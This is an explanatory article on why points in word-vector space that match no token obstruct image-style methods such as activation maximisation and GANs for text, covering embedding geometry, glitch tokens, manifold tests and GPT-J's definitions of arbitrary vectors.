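# Points in word-vector space that match no word, and why they obstruct image-style generation methods for text

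## Word vectors and the two image methods tried on them

A language model is a neural network that processes or produces text. Neural networks compute only with numbers, so the text has to be converted into numbers first. A fixed procedure splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary that the developers choose before training. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called its word vector. Every word vector in a model contains the same number of values, say 1,000, so each one is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Because the vocabulary is finite and the space is continuous, almost every point in the space matches no token.

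Such off-vocabulary points (some authors call them "nokens") matter because neural-network methods mostly work by changing numbers in small steps, and a small step away from a word vector lands between words. Two such methods did very well on images in the 2010s. Activation maximisation builds a picture of what some part of a network responds to, and the generative adversarial network makes new pictures that resemble real ones. Researchers then tried both on text, where the gaps between words caused problems.

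### From tokens to vectors

A model keeps its word vectors in an embedding table, one row per token. The usual notation picks rows out of the table with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at one token and 0 everywhere else. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, write the whole operation as

E = XM

where M is the embedding table, X is a stack of one-hot vectors with one row for each position in the text, and E is the resulting stack of word vectors. Their own network used 1,024 numbers per word. Four tokens and two dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic:

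| Token | One-hot vector | Word vector (row of M) |
|---|---|---|
| green | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| red | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| cat | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| the | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

For the text "red cat", X has the rows (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying by M copies out the matching rows of the table, (1, 2) and (−2, 1). The multiplication also works with rows that are not one-hot. With the row (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), the product is 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 2) = (1.6, 1.4), which is not the vector of any token. Allowing weighted mixtures in place of one-hot choices is called relaxation. It is attractive because the weights can change gradually, without an abrupt switch between "green" and "red".

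How close is (1.6, 1.4) to a word? A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at a right angle score 0. In the toy table, "green" and "red" score 0.8, and "red" and "cat" score exactly 0.

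Nearest-word projection replaces a vector with the token whose vector is closest to it. The result can depend on how closeness is measured. By straight-line distance, the point (1.6, 1.4) is closest to "green", at 0.57, followed by "red" at 0.85 and "the" at 1.42. By cosine similarity, it is closest to "the", at 0.998 compared with 0.968 for "green", because cosine ignores length and the short vector for "the" points in almost the same direction as the point's vector.

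Off-vocabulary points can be useful. A soft prompt, for example, is a sequence of vectors placed before a model's input. The developer trains these vectors directly to improve the model's performance on a task, without requiring any of them to match a token, and can leave the model's own weights (the numbers that training normally adjusts) unchanged.

### Activation maximisation on images

An image classifier passes pixel values through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The last layer gives a score for every class of object. Training uses the gradient, a list of how fast the result would change if each adjustable number alone rose slightly. These numbers are usually the network's weights, but activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead.

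Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method as a search for the input

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron on image x. The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so the search cannot win merely by turning everything up. They started from random pixels, computed the gradient of the activation, moved the pixels a step in that direction, rescaled the image to the average size of their training examples, and repeated until the activation stopped rising by much. Their images were handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 × 12. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and some neurons in the third layer produced shapes like digits. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels the search no longer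 settled on a single answer.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a full-scale classifier, which they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In place of a fixed size they subtracted a penalty. Their search looks for the image I with the highest value of

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score of the chosen class and λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image. They maximised the raw score and avoided the class probability, since a search can raise the probability of "goose" just by making every other class less likely.

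With weak constraints or none, the search tends to end in noise. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show gradient ascent on a classifier's "bell pepper" output turning one field of random specks into another, which the classifier labelled a bell pepper though no person would. Similarly, a search that starts from a real photograph of a school bus can barely alter it and still have it classified as "ostrich". Gradient ascent follows any change that raises the output, and many pixel patterns that raise it never occur in photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace part of the noise to the operations these networks use to shrink an image from layer to layer, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

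The remedy is to confine the search to images that look natural. A term added to the objective for this purpose is a regulariser, and the assumption about natural images behind it is a prior. Olah and colleagues sort the techniques into three families:

- Frequency penalties act on the noise directly. The search pays for differences between neighbouring pixels (their "total variation"), or blurs the image a little at every step. Real edges suffer along with the noise.
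- Transformation robustness demands that the neuron still respond after small random changes. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5 per cent before each step. Fine-grained noise rarely survives this.
- Learned priors come from a model of real images. One version searches among the images that a separate generator network can draw.

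Penalties and random shifts mostly repair local texture. Nguyen and colleagues note that a "bell pepper" image made with such hand-designed priors may show several scattered shiny green fragments but no whole pepper. A generator is better at producing a whole object. The one they describe turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the search adjusts the code, so many pixels change together. But a generator that has learned to draw peppers will draw a convincing one, which makes it hard to tell how much of that pepper the classifier had learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same criticism and presents a technique for large modern networks that works without a strong learned prior.

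Recent papers still use the basic recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation still often produces high-frequency artefacts, and uses random rotation, scaling and cropping to counter them. *VITAL* (2025) adds penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values to clear up the remaining noise. *SALVE* (2025) combines both penalties with random transformations, and applies them to features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the classifier's activations.

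### How a generative adversarial network learns

Activation maximisation examines a network that already exists. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a way of training a new one to produce images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks act on one quantity:

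V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random lists z

V is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability and generated ones a low probability. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to raise V and adjusting the generator's weights to lower it. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, training can end only when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator returns ½ for every image. In practice, the generator's early images are so crude that the discriminator gives them probabilities near zero, where the last term of V has almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point and a much stronger gradient at the start.

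No real image ever enters the generator. Everything it learns arrives through the discriminator, by a route that Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, write out with the chain rule of calculus. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the generator's gradient is a product:

(change in D per change in each pixel) × (change in each pixel per change in G's weights)

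The pixel term shows which pixels to lighten or darken slightly so that the discriminator rates the image as more real. Multiplying it by the other term converts those pixel changes into changes to the generator's weights. Each update requires a slightly different image, and such an image always exists.

### The obstacle in text

Text does not always have meaningful intermediate values. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler explain that a pixel can fade from green to red as its green value falls and its red value rises, and every stage is a colour. There are no such intermediate stages between the words "green" and "red" that a person could read.

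In 2009, Erhan and colleagues wrote that their techniques assume the input patterns can be displayed and mean something to people. Images can be displayed even when their pixel values fall outside the range of the training data. Erhan and colleagues let their optimised pixels leave that range, because keeping them within it made the results worse on the digits, and they printed negative values as black, zero as grey and positive values as white. Researchers could also see when a result had failed, as with the bell pepper that was only noise, then add a penalty and look again. A vector such as (1.6, 1.4) gives them nothing to look at, so they cannot tell by eye whether the search has found something sensible or the textual equivalent of noise.

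Ordinary digital images are also discrete, because their files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. But rounding to the nearest whole number shifts a value by at most half a step, which no viewer notices. Rounding (1.6, 1.4) to "green", by contrast, discards everything that "red" contributed, and rounding by cosine similarity gives "the" instead.

For a GAN, the problem arises during training. If the generator ends by picking its highest-scoring token, a small change in its weights usually leaves the pick unchanged, and Kim and colleagues point out that the gradient through such a step is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) lists one-hot words among the things a GAN generator cannot produce, because every generator must be differentiable. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* that the discriminator's feedback calls for a slight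 change, but the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to it. *Deep Generative Models for Discrete Genotype Simulation* (2025) describes the same gradient problem with genetic data, where each entry can only be 0, 1 or 2.

Both methods therefore involve the same trade-off. If the vectors in E can vary freely, the method can use gradients, but the result is usually a vector that matches no word. Restricting the vectors to those of real tokens makes the result readable but removes the gradient.

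### Three questions inside "has no meaning"

Whether a point between words has meaning is three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Anyone with the embedding table can check whether a point in word-vector space matches a word. Nearly every point matches none, because the space is continuous and the list of tokens is finite, so a missing match alone is not evidence about the model.

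A model returns some output for any vector, including (1.6, 1.4), because the layers after the embedding table multiply and add whatever they receive. Only experiment can show whether the effect is consistent, meaning that the vector changes the output in the same way in different sentences and that a slightly different vector has a slightly different effect. Soft prompts depend on off-vocabulary vectors having usable effects. In a comparable case from vision, a classifier responds strongly to noise that no person recognises and labels it "bell pepper".

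A description of a vector that matches no word is faithful if it correctly conveys how the model treats the vector. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, doubts that such a description is possible in general. He considers the analogy puzzles popular with word vectors, such as finding the word that is to "woman" as "king" is to "man". The best answer may be a point midway between two words. Neither word is then correct, and no word names the point between them, so one can describe it only in terms of its neighbours. Offert argues from the structure of the space and reports no experiment, and his argument is strongest against one-word descriptions. The toy table has no word for (1.6, 1.4), but "mostly green, with some red" could describe it accurately if the model treated the vector as such a blend. Nearest-word projection would report "green" whether or not the model did so.

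Offert extends the doubt to pictures. A regulariser represents whatever excites a neuron in terms of natural images, so he argues that even a readable picture is already an interpretation.

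## How sparsely words fill the space

Nearly every point in word-vector space matches no token. The tokens are also sparse, because a vocabulary is tiny compared with the room that hundreds or thousands of dimensions provide. If the tokens lay close together, rounding a vector to a word might do as little harm as rounding a pixel value to a whole number.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 30,522 tokens in 768 dimensions. GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, has 50,257 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. Vocabularies have grown since then. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens in 2,880 dimensions, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 196,608 tokens in 4,096 dimensions for a bilingual model.

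### How close a random direction comes to a word

Pick a direction at random in a space of d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Its cosine similarity with any one word vector averages 0 and typically deviates from 0 by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for GPT-J. The chance that a single cosine exceeds some value t is roughly e^(−dt²/2). With V word vectors to compare, the largest cosine will be near the value of t at which V times this chance equals 1:

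V × e^(−dt²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln V / d)

| Model | Tokens (V) | Dimensions (d) | Largest cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 30,522 | 768 | 0.16 |
| GPT-J | 50,257 | 4,096 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss | 201,088 | 2,880 | 0.09 |
| Solar Open | 196,608 | 4,096 | 0.08 |

The formula gives slightly high values, and a more careful calculation for BERT gives about 0.15. In GPT-J, the closest word to a random direction is about 86 degrees away. A larger vocabulary barely reduces this angle, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of V. Raising the chance level to 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions would take more than 10^200 tokens.

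A second calculation asks what share of all directions comes reasonably close to a word, say within 30 degrees. In two dimensions, a single word covers 60 of the 360 degrees, or one sixth. In three dimensions it covers about 7 per cent, and in high dimensions each further dimension roughly halves the share. The general approximation for an angle θ is

share ≈ (sin θ)^(d−1) / (cos θ × √(2πd))

For 30 degrees and 768 dimensions, this is about 2 × 10^−233 per word. Multiplying by BERT's 30,522 tokens gives about 10^−228.

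Both results assume a random direction, and the first also assumes that the word vectors are spread evenly across all directions. If the words crowd together instead, a random direction will usually be even further from all of them, since many words then cover the same small region. But text methods rarely produce random vectors. Many of the vectors they produce start from words or mix several words, and crowding brings those vectors closer to words.

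### The direction that GPT-J's tokens share

In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) measured where GPT-J's tokens lie before asking the model to define points that match no token. The token vectors have lengths close to 2. If they pointed evenly in all directions, they would nearly cancel out, and their mean would have a length of about 0.01. The actual mean has a length of 1.718, and most tokens lie about 1 away from it.

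These measurements imply that a typical token has a cosine of about 0.86 with the mean vector. Two tokens picked at random have a cosine of about 0.74 with each other, ten times the cosine expected by chance between a random direction and its closest token. A cosine of 0.7 between an optimised vector and a GPT-J token may therefore show only that the vector contains the component nearly all the tokens share.

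mwatkins first pictured the tokens as occupying the overlap of two thin spherical shells, one of radius 2 around the origin and one of radius 1 around the mean. Commenters on the post corrected this picture. One of them, leogao, generated 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions from a single bell-shaped cloud, whose centre was 3 units from zero along every axis. The points appeared to form a shell of radius 100 around the origin and a much smaller one around their own mean. Nothing about the cloud was shell-like in the ordinary sense. A squared distance in 1,000 dimensions is a sum of 1,000 contributions, and their random highs and lows mostly cancel, so nearly all the points end up at almost the same distance from whatever reference point one chooses. Carl Feynman, another commenter, concluded that the tokens lie in infinitely many such shells, and mwatkins added a note to the post accepting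 this.

The three GPT-J measurements are also related, because in any set of vectors the average squared length equals the squared length of the mean plus the average squared distance from the mean. Here 1.718² + 1² is 3.95, which is close to 2². The length of the mean is still surprising, as the commenter Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out. He suggested that it might be an artefact of training or reflect something all words have in common.

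Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trace a shift of this kind to the training procedure. They consider models that use the same table to read tokens and to predict them. At each prediction, the model has an internal vector h and gives every token i a probability p_i. Training moves the correct token's vector towards h in proportion to 1 − p_i, and every other token's vector away from h in proportion to p_i. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these movements cancel, and plain gradient descent leaves the mean vector unchanged. But most developers train language models with Adam, a method that enlarges the updates of parameters whose past gradients were small. Rare tokens have small gradients, so their updates grow, the movements no longer cancel and the whole table drifts.

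Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by giving all tokens the same scaling. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, ordinary Adam produced a mean vector 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as the average word vector. The shared scaling cut this ratio to 0.03 or less. It also raised the correlation between tokens' cosine similarities and human judgements of word similarity from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55. A long mean vector is unnecessary for representing meaning and seems to obscure it. The explanation may not carry over to GPT-J's input vectors, because GPT-J uses separate vector tables for input and prediction.

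Subtracting the mean makes the remaining directions much more even, according to earlier work cited by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, but it does not remove the clusters. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, grouped the GPT tokens by distance and found that words with related meanings tended to land in the same group. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds similar structure in the vocabulary matrix of gpt-oss-120b. Some of the matrix's main directions pick out Chinese characters, numbers or programming terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", though one mixes "auditor" with "Avatar" and "vamp".

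Token frequency also affects the geometry. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked word vectors through the later part of training in two model families, Pythia and SmolLM2. The vectors of common tokens stayed close to their average positions, while those of rarer tokens moved further from theirs. The effect was much weaker in EuroBERT, whose developers had balanced the training text across languages.

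### Tokens that training hardly touched

In a bell-shaped cloud in 4,096 dimensions, practically every point's distance from the mean would be within 10 per cent of the typical distance. GPT-J has about 1,500 points outside that range. Around 1,000 of them are unusually close to the mean, some at a distance of only 0.06.

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens closest to GPT-J's overall mean by accident. When they tried to label each of their clusters with the token nearest its centre, the same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " attRot" and " TheNitromeFan", though they had no connection with the clusters. Many of these strings were among the tokens closest to the mean. The 50 closest, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", lie 0.06 to 0.15 from it. GPT-3 models often could not repeat the strange strings when asked, and ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".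 People now call them glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary came from a broad scrape of the web, including usernames and the inner workings of online shops, while the model learned from more carefully selected text. Some tokens would therefore have appeared in training rarely or never. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed the link using OLMo, an open model whose training data let them count how often each token occurred. Their measures of a token's vector closely tracked this count. They also searched many other models for under-trained tokens and tested the candidates with prompts that should have made the model repeat them. They counted a candidate as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent. They confirmed 200 of the 999 candidates in GPT-J, and in most models the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the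 vocabulary.

Rare training explains the behaviour of these tokens better than their location. mwatkins reports a consensus that their vectors had hardly moved from their random starting values. But independent random vectors centred on zero would point in unrelated directions. The 50 vectors closest to the mean all lie within 0.15 of a point 1.718 from the origin, so they must point in nearly the same direction, and something must have given them a shared component. Land and Bartolo describe a process that could do this when a model uses a single table to read and predict tokens. Every prediction then pushes the tokens absent from training in a similar direction, because they are never the right answer. But GPT-J has separate tables, and in that case they expect an untrained input vector to keep its small starting value or shrink towards zero. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted that they had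 no good argument for why glitch tokens gather near the mean. In GPT-2 XL, they found that such tokens tend to be as far from the mean as possible.

Glitch tokens show that a vector can match a token exactly without the model having learned how to use that token. They also make nearest-word projection unreliable for mixtures. Three unrelated GPT-J tokens each lie about 1 from the mean vector, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. An equal mixture of the three is therefore about √(2/3), or 0.82, from each token, but only about √(1/3), or 0.58, from the mean. Since " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies almost exactly at the mean, it is closer to the mixture than any of the three tokens are. The same arithmetic probably explains why the centres of whole clusters led Rumbelow and Watkins to these tokens.

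### Rare images and isolated words

When Rumbelow and Watkins tried to adapt activation maximisation to language models, they named two difficulties: tokens are discrete, and they fill the embedding space only sparsely. Sparsity cannot be the whole problem, because natural images are also extremely rare among the possible arrays of pixels. The handwritten digits that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009 had 28 × 28 pixels, which allow 2^784 different arrays, or about 10^236, even in pure black and white. If 10^27 of these arrays would pass for a digit, they would still make up only about 10^−209 of the total. Yet gradient ascent on the pixels produced digit-like shapes for some neurons.

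If you brighten a photograph slightly, move its subject a little to the left or thicken the stroke of a handwritten 7, the result is still an image of the same kind. A search that has reached a natural-looking image can therefore keep improving it through a long series of small changes, with every image along the way still looking natural. Small changes to a word vector, however, produce points that match no word. In GPT-J, the distance between two unrelated tokens is about 1.4, compared with a vector length of 2. Related words are closer together, but there is still no word between them for the search to visit.

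This also explains why the image remedies do not transfer directly to text. A regulariser such as total variation gives a slightly more natural image a slightly better score, so the search has a gradient to follow. A rule that accepts only exact word vectors provides no such gradient, while a rule that rewards closeness to a word provides one that pulls the search towards whichever word is already nearby.

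### Whether word vectors lie on a smooth surface

The gap would matter less if the tokens were samples from a smooth surface, as cities are points on the surface of the Earth. A search could then move along the surface from one word to the next, and points between words might represent intermediate meanings. Such a surface is called a manifold, and it can have any number of dimensions. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie close to a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A surface that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points, so the hypothesis is only meaningful for tokens if it limits how sharply the surface can bend.

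Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether tokens lie on a smooth surface by counting each token's neighbours. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the area and thus the expected number of neighbours. On a smooth surface of k dimensions, the number grows as the radius to the power k, so plotting its logarithm against that of the radius gives a straight line with slope k. Robinson and colleagues made this plot for each token and rejected the smooth-surface hypothesis wherever the slope changed by more than chance would explain. They also tested a looser hypothesis, a surface with some extra small-scale thickness, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but never to rise.

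| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a smooth surface | Median dimension at small radii | Median dimension at larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

In every model except Pythia, some tokens were also inconsistent with the looser structure. These include "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may sit where differently shaped regions meet.

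The number of tokens that fail the test is weak evidence on its own, because uncorrected tests with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would reject about 50 tokens in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral by chance alone. The smallest p-values are stronger evidence. They are between about 5 × 10^−9 and 3 × 10^−7, and Robinson and colleagues report them with an allowance for multiple testing. The estimated dimension also varies greatly from token to token within a model, whereas a single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. A pass is inconclusive, and a rejection can mean that the surface bends sharply instead of breaking. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts containing the irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they leave that experiment to others.

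*The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), an earlier study of three of these models, proposed that the token space is a patchwork of smooth pieces with different dimensions. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) puts every piece at 14 dimensions or fewer in one model with 4,096-dimensional vectors. That fits the larger-radius figures in the table but not the small-radius ones, so the estimated dimension depends heavily on the scale of the measurement.

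Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how many dimensions the token vectors occupy. *Chaos in reason* estimates the dimension of a table of about 150,000 tokens from the distances between them, finds it far lower than for random vectors, and infers that the tokens lie on a low-dimensional manifold. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* samples up to 20,000 of the 151,643 tokens in a small DeepSeek model and conjectures that the full vocabulary uses all 1,536 dimensions. They could both be right if their methods measure different properties. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is two-dimensional up close but extends in three dimensions. Neither result shows that the vectors lie on a smooth surface, and Robinson and colleagues consider a single dimension estimate for a whole table unreliable when the dimension varies from place to place.

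Researchers who still need smoothness have moved to weaker claims. Bernas and colleagues assume only that each small neighbourhood of related words lies close to one or a few smooth surfaces. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, accepts that the raw word vectors fail the test and looks for smoothness in the vectors that later layers compute from them. In six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok estimates that these vectors occupy a surface with only 1 to 3 per cent as many dimensions as the space around it. Each token then corresponds to the region of the surface where the model would rate that token the most likely to come next. On this account, a vector between words is normal inside the model, and the vocabulary is a coarse set of labels for a continuous range of states. But a method that optimises input vectors starts from the raw word vectors,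 which remain separate points with no known smooth path between them.

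## How a language model responds to a vector that is no word

A language model accepts any vector as input, so an experimenter can overwrite one row of the embedding table with arbitrary numbers, use that row's token in a prompt and let the model continue the text. The continuation gives some evidence of how the later layers processed the numbers.

### Random points

mwatkins used this method to survey the space around GPT-J's tokens. The prompt was "A typical definition of '...' is", with the inserted vector between the inner quotation marks, and GPT-J completed the sentence. The survey covered 112 distances from the mean of all the token vectors, with 100 random points at each. For comparison, most tokens lie about 1 from the mean.

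| Distance from the mean | Common subjects of GPT-J's definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | people who are members of a group |
| about 1 | group members, with some definitions about authority, states of being or being able to do something |
| just beyond 1 | also religious orders, royalty, outcasts, landscape features and holes; animals from about 1.2, plants from about 2.4 |
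| 2 to 200 | small, round, flat or pointed things; cloth, metal, wood |
| beyond 500 | people in a group united by some common characteristic |

The row for distance 1 matters most because random points there are as far from the mean as real words are, yet GPT-J hardly ever gave them the kind of specific definition it gives a real word. The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, where there are no tokens. One commenter guessed that vectors of this size are typical of concepts that take several tokens to spell, such as "spotted salamander", which would make these points similar to vectors for phrases. Nobody in the discussion tested the idea.

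The wording of the prompt changed the results most near the mean. With "According to the dictionary, '...' means", about 90 per cent of the definitions at distance 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'". When the prompt named the Oxford English Dictionary, 95 per cent were "'to be' or 'to have'". The word "means" seems to lead the model to give a verb, whereas "a typical definition" had led it to give a noun. Close to the mean, then, the definition depends mostly on the prompt. From about distance 1 outwards, the three prompts gave similar results, including the small round objects and the religious orders.

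### Definitions of nothing

A random vector probably gives the model almost nothing to define, so the model writes the most probable definition for an unspecified word. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (mwatkins, 2024) provides the best evidence for this by leaving the vector out and asking models to define an empty pair of quotation marks. GPT-J described a person in a group with a common trait. The base version of GPT-4, which was not trained as an assistant, gave "a person who is not a member of the clergy" under eleven wordings of the question. Sixteen open models given random vectors also described members of groups, and several independently described people who are not Mormons.

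These answers are oddly specific for a default, possibly because the models in these tests chose the most probable token at every step (a setting called temperature zero). A commenter pointed out that this can lead to an unlikely phrase through a series of likely words. For example, "Church" is a natural next word after the bland opening "A person who is not a member of the", and few names commonly follow "Church of". The commenter predicted that sampling words in proportion to their probabilities would give a more representative set of answers. GPT-4's base model still wrote about non-Christians and holes at temperatures of 0.33 and 0.5, but those settings also favour the most likely words. Neither commenters nor mwatkins could explain the small round things.

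Other commenters suggested that the cause was layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector at each position to a standard size before a layer uses it. The most detailed version, which the commenter had not checked, appeared under mwatkins's *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024). Suppose an early layer adds a marker to the inserted vector, meaning roughly "this is the word to define", and a later layer relies on that marker. If the inserted vector is enormous, rescaling shrinks the marker along with everything else until the later layer cannot detect it. The model would then respond as if there were no word, which would explain why the definitions very far out resemble those at the mean.

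mwatkins replied that the empty quotation marks produce the same definitions without any unusual vector, and concluded that normalisation could not be central. The reply does show that normalisation is unnecessary for the generic definitions. It does not show that normalisation plays no part with huge vectors, because an empty prompt and a marker too small to find could both leave the model with nothing to define.

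### Moving away from a word

By contrast, GPT-J can still define a real word after its vector has been shifted. mwatkins found the generic definitions while studying how GPT-J stores spelling. Subtracting a direction associated with the first letter H from the vector for "hatred" could stop GPT-J from reporting that the word begins with H, but the model still defined it as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". Only much larger shifts made the definition circular and then generic. Shifts in random directions eventually had the same effect.

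Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether small shifts in a word's vector have predictable effects on meaning. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 models and built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them. They then scaled this direction to 0.35 times the length of a word's vector, added it to that vector, and rescaled the result to the vector's original length. If the direction is at right angles to the word vector, this turns the vector by about 19 degrees.

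The model then had to choose which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across scales, this side effect was proportional to the cosine similarity between the direction of the shift and the direction being measured. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. So near a word, off-vocabulary points have graded effects that are predictable from the geometry. Kozlowski and colleagues chose the size of the shift because early trials showed that it left the word's basic definition intact, so their result does not extend to points far from any word.

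A word's meaning survives much further out in the direction away from the mean. mwatkins took ten words, drew a line from the mean through each word's vector, and asked GPT-J for definitions at points along it. The vector for "broccoli" lies about 1 from the mean, but GPT-J still described a green, edible vegetable at a distance of 145, then switched abruptly to a person in a group. The other words lost their specific definitions at distances between roughly 120 and 230. Moving towards the mean had a much stronger effect. At 0.51, about half the original distance, GPT-J defined "broccoli" as "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family".

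Normalisation probably explains much of this asymmetry. GPT-J's token vectors share a component, their mean, which is about 1.7 long. The part that distinguishes "broccoli" from other words is only about 1 long. Stretching this distinctive part tenfold makes it dominate the sum, and normalisation then removes the excess length. Halving the distinctive part leaves a vector made up mostly of the shared component.

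### Between two words

mwatkins also divided the straight line between each pair of the ten words into ten steps. This is the path from "radio" to "laundry":

| Step | Distance from the mean | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.03 to 0.80 | "a broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves to convey information" |
| 4 | 0.76 | a broadcast medium other than cable or satellite |
| 5 | 0.75 | a broadcast station with an allocated frequency |
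| 6 | 0.77 | "a place where people go to buy or sell things" |
| 7 | 0.82 | "a place where clothes are washed" |
| 8–9 | 0.89 to 0.97 | "to wash or cleanse by means of water" |
| 10 | 1.07 | "to wash or clean clothes" |

The definition switches just past the midpoint, and the only intermediate result, a shop or market, is not a blend of radio and laundry. The path passes within about 0.75 of the mean. GPT-J gives random points at that distance almost only generic definitions, yet it still wrote about broadcasting there. Distance from the mean is therefore a poor guide to whether a point has a specific effect, and direction matters more.

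A few of the 45 pairs produced blends. GPT-J described a point between "purple" and "trumpet" as a showy, trumpet-shaped flower, usually red or purple. It described a point between "Laos" and "trumpet" as a trumpet-like instrument in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. Its descriptions of other midpoints were generic, and when mwatkins took smaller steps across several boundaries, the descriptions still changed abruptly at most of them.

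*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) argues that models give meaning to interpolated vectors even when the vectors match no well-defined concept. The purple flower fits that description, but mwatkins's results suggest that such cases are uncommon. The definitions don't show how sharply the model's probabilities change, because GPT-J always chose the most probable token. If the probability of a laundry definition rose gradually from 49 to 51 per cent, the text would still switch all at once.

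In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) measured the probabilities of a model's answers. One test mixed the vectors of three things with different colours, such as blood, grass and sky, with half the weight on the first and a quarter on each of the others. A model that preserved the mixture would answer "What color is it?" with red at a probability of 50 per cent, but the average was 99.5 per cent. When Backour tried 325 different sets of weights in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, nearly all gave almost pure red, green or blue, with narrow boundaries between the three colours.

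A larger test used 1,000 word pairs, such as "lava" and "fridge", with questions like "hot or cold?". Backour measured how far the model's inner vector moved from its value for one word towards its value for the other. The score was 1 if this position always matched the mixture's weights and 0 if it jumped from one word to the other at the halfway point. At the last layer, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.33. Networks of the same design with random, untrained weights averaged 0.73, so training causes most, but not all, of the sharpness. Larger models preserved mixtures less well, with the score falling from 0.63 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.13 in the largest.

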